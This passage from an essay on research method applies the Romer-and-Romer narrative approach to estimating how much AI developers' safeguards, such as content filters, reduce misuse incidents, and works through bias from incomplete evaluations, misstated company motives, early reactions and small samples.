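Here s is the strictness of the safeguards, y is log incidents a year later, and v is every influence on s other than r. With a variance of 1 for both r and v, a plain comparison gave a slope of zero instead of the correct −0.4, which is a 33% cut in incidents. If the developer's evaluation recorded r exactly, regressing s on the evaluation would leave only v. Log incidents fall by 0.4 when v rises by one unit, so the analyst would get the correct slope.

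Now suppose the evaluation leaves a fifth of the variance in risk unexplained, because the safety team also knew things that it did not write down. Part of the response to risk then remains in the supposed shock, and the estimate is

−0.4 + (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 1) = −0.4 + 0.095 = −0.305

The safeguard now appears to cut incidents by 26%. The remaining bias is small in this example because other influences on safeguards vary a lot. If v had a variance of only 0.1, the estimate would be +0.27, and the safeguard would appear harmful.

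The evaluation must test the model without the new safeguard. The Fed's forecasts almost always assumed that interest rates would not change in the very near future, so they indicated what the committee expected if it did nothing. Testing a model that already has its new filter would measure the danger and the response to it together.

Decisions must also vary among models with similar results. As in comparisons across models, there is no such variation to study if a threshold alone determines which models get the filter. The method works best when companies sometimes depart from their usual practice for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a shortage of computing power to run the filter.

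Sample size is a further problem. The Fed's committee met at least eight times a year, so Romer and Romer had enough meetings over 28 years to estimate 18 coefficients. A developer that releases four major models a year would have only 12 decisions after three years, fewer than the coefficients to be estimated. Analysts would have to combine data from several companies or condense each evaluation into one or two scores, and those scores could leave out the danger that prompted the safeguard.

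Much of what a developer knows may be in the written part of its evaluation. Aruoba and Drechsel extend the Fed method by using the text of staff documents as well as the numerical forecasts. An analyst could do the same with the passages where a safety team explains its concerns about a model, provided the team wrote them before the company chose its safeguards.

An analyst who can recognise a false alarm can use it to estimate a safeguard's effect. Suppose a faulty test leads a company to put a strict filter on a harmless model. The company responded to expected risk, but the real risk had not changed, so its decision to adopt the filter was unrelated to the incidents that would have occurred without it. Controlling for the evaluation removes this useful case along with those that would bias the estimate. This makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as Romer and Romer point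 out about the Fed's mistaken forecasts.

### Hidden motives, early reactions and small numbers

Companies have reasons to misstate their motives. A company that finds a dangerous flaw may describe the fix as routine maintenance to avoid a lawsuit, while one that wants to save money may present a limit on use as a safety measure. The first misstatement does more damage to the analysis. Suppose coders classify 40 decisions as routine, but 10 of them were responses to danger that would have raised log incidents by 0.8. If each safeguard lowers log incidents by 0.4, the average estimate is

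−0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.2

A true cut of 33% looks like a cut of 18%. If a company instead gives a false safety reason for a routine decision, the coders exclude a useful case, which mostly makes the estimate less precise. Romer and Romer accepted this loss of precision when they took politicians at their word about fighting a recession. For AI, documents disclosed in lawsuits could show how often a company's public reasons match its private ones.

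The analyst can also test whether past incidents, growth in use or evaluation results predict the decisions the coders kept. Past output growth strongly predicted legislated tax changes in general (p = 0.002), but it did not significantly predict Romer and Romer's selected tax changes as a group (p = 0.78). For the selected tax rises meant to reduce deficits, however, the p-value was 0.05, perhaps because weak growth creates deficits that governments must later address. A company might similarly describe a filter as part of a long-run plan when the plan began after a series of incidents.

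Passing such a test is only partly reassuring. With a dozen decisions, the test could easily miss a real pattern, and it can't detect when a developer acted on private information.

When people know about a safeguard in advance, its effects can begin before its official start date. Suppose a law will require filters in a year's time. Some companies install them early, which reduces incidents from 100 a month to 80 by the month before the deadline. The remaining companies then comply, and incidents fall to 70. If nothing else changed, the law cut incidents by 30%, but comparing the months just before and after the deadline would give a cut of 12.5%.

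An event can contain news even if people have discussed it for years. The European Union formally adopted new capital rules for banks on 26 June 2013, after long negotiations. Fernández-Gallardo and colleagues found that the cost of insuring against European banks' defaults fell sharply that day, which suggests that investors had not fully expected the rules. Few AI safeguards have a market price that reacts that quickly, so an analyst would probably have to look for changes in use or attempted abuse around the time a safeguard is announced.

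A routine decision may also come with other changes. Some of the tax rises that Romer and Romer used came with spending cuts, which could also affect output. Likewise, a planned update that includes both a filter and a stronger model violates the exclusion restriction.

Even if the coders make no mistakes, a handful of decisions can't support a precise estimate. Suppose other causes make the log change in incidents after each decision vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of −0.4, we would need

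n = (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.4)² ≈ 32 decisions

With only five cases, an estimate of −0.4 would be compatible with anything from a 67% cut in incidents to a 35% rise. A single unusual case can also change the estimate a lot. When Romer and Romer left out the tax cut of 1948, one version of their estimate fell from 2.93% to 2.20%, even though they had dozens of other tax changes.

Developers could make more decisions usable by keeping a dated record of each one. The record would include the company's reason for acting when it did, its latest evaluation results without the safeguard, the other changes in the same release, and the systems the safeguard covered. An independent auditor could hold a copy so that nobody could rewrite the reasons after seeing the outcome.
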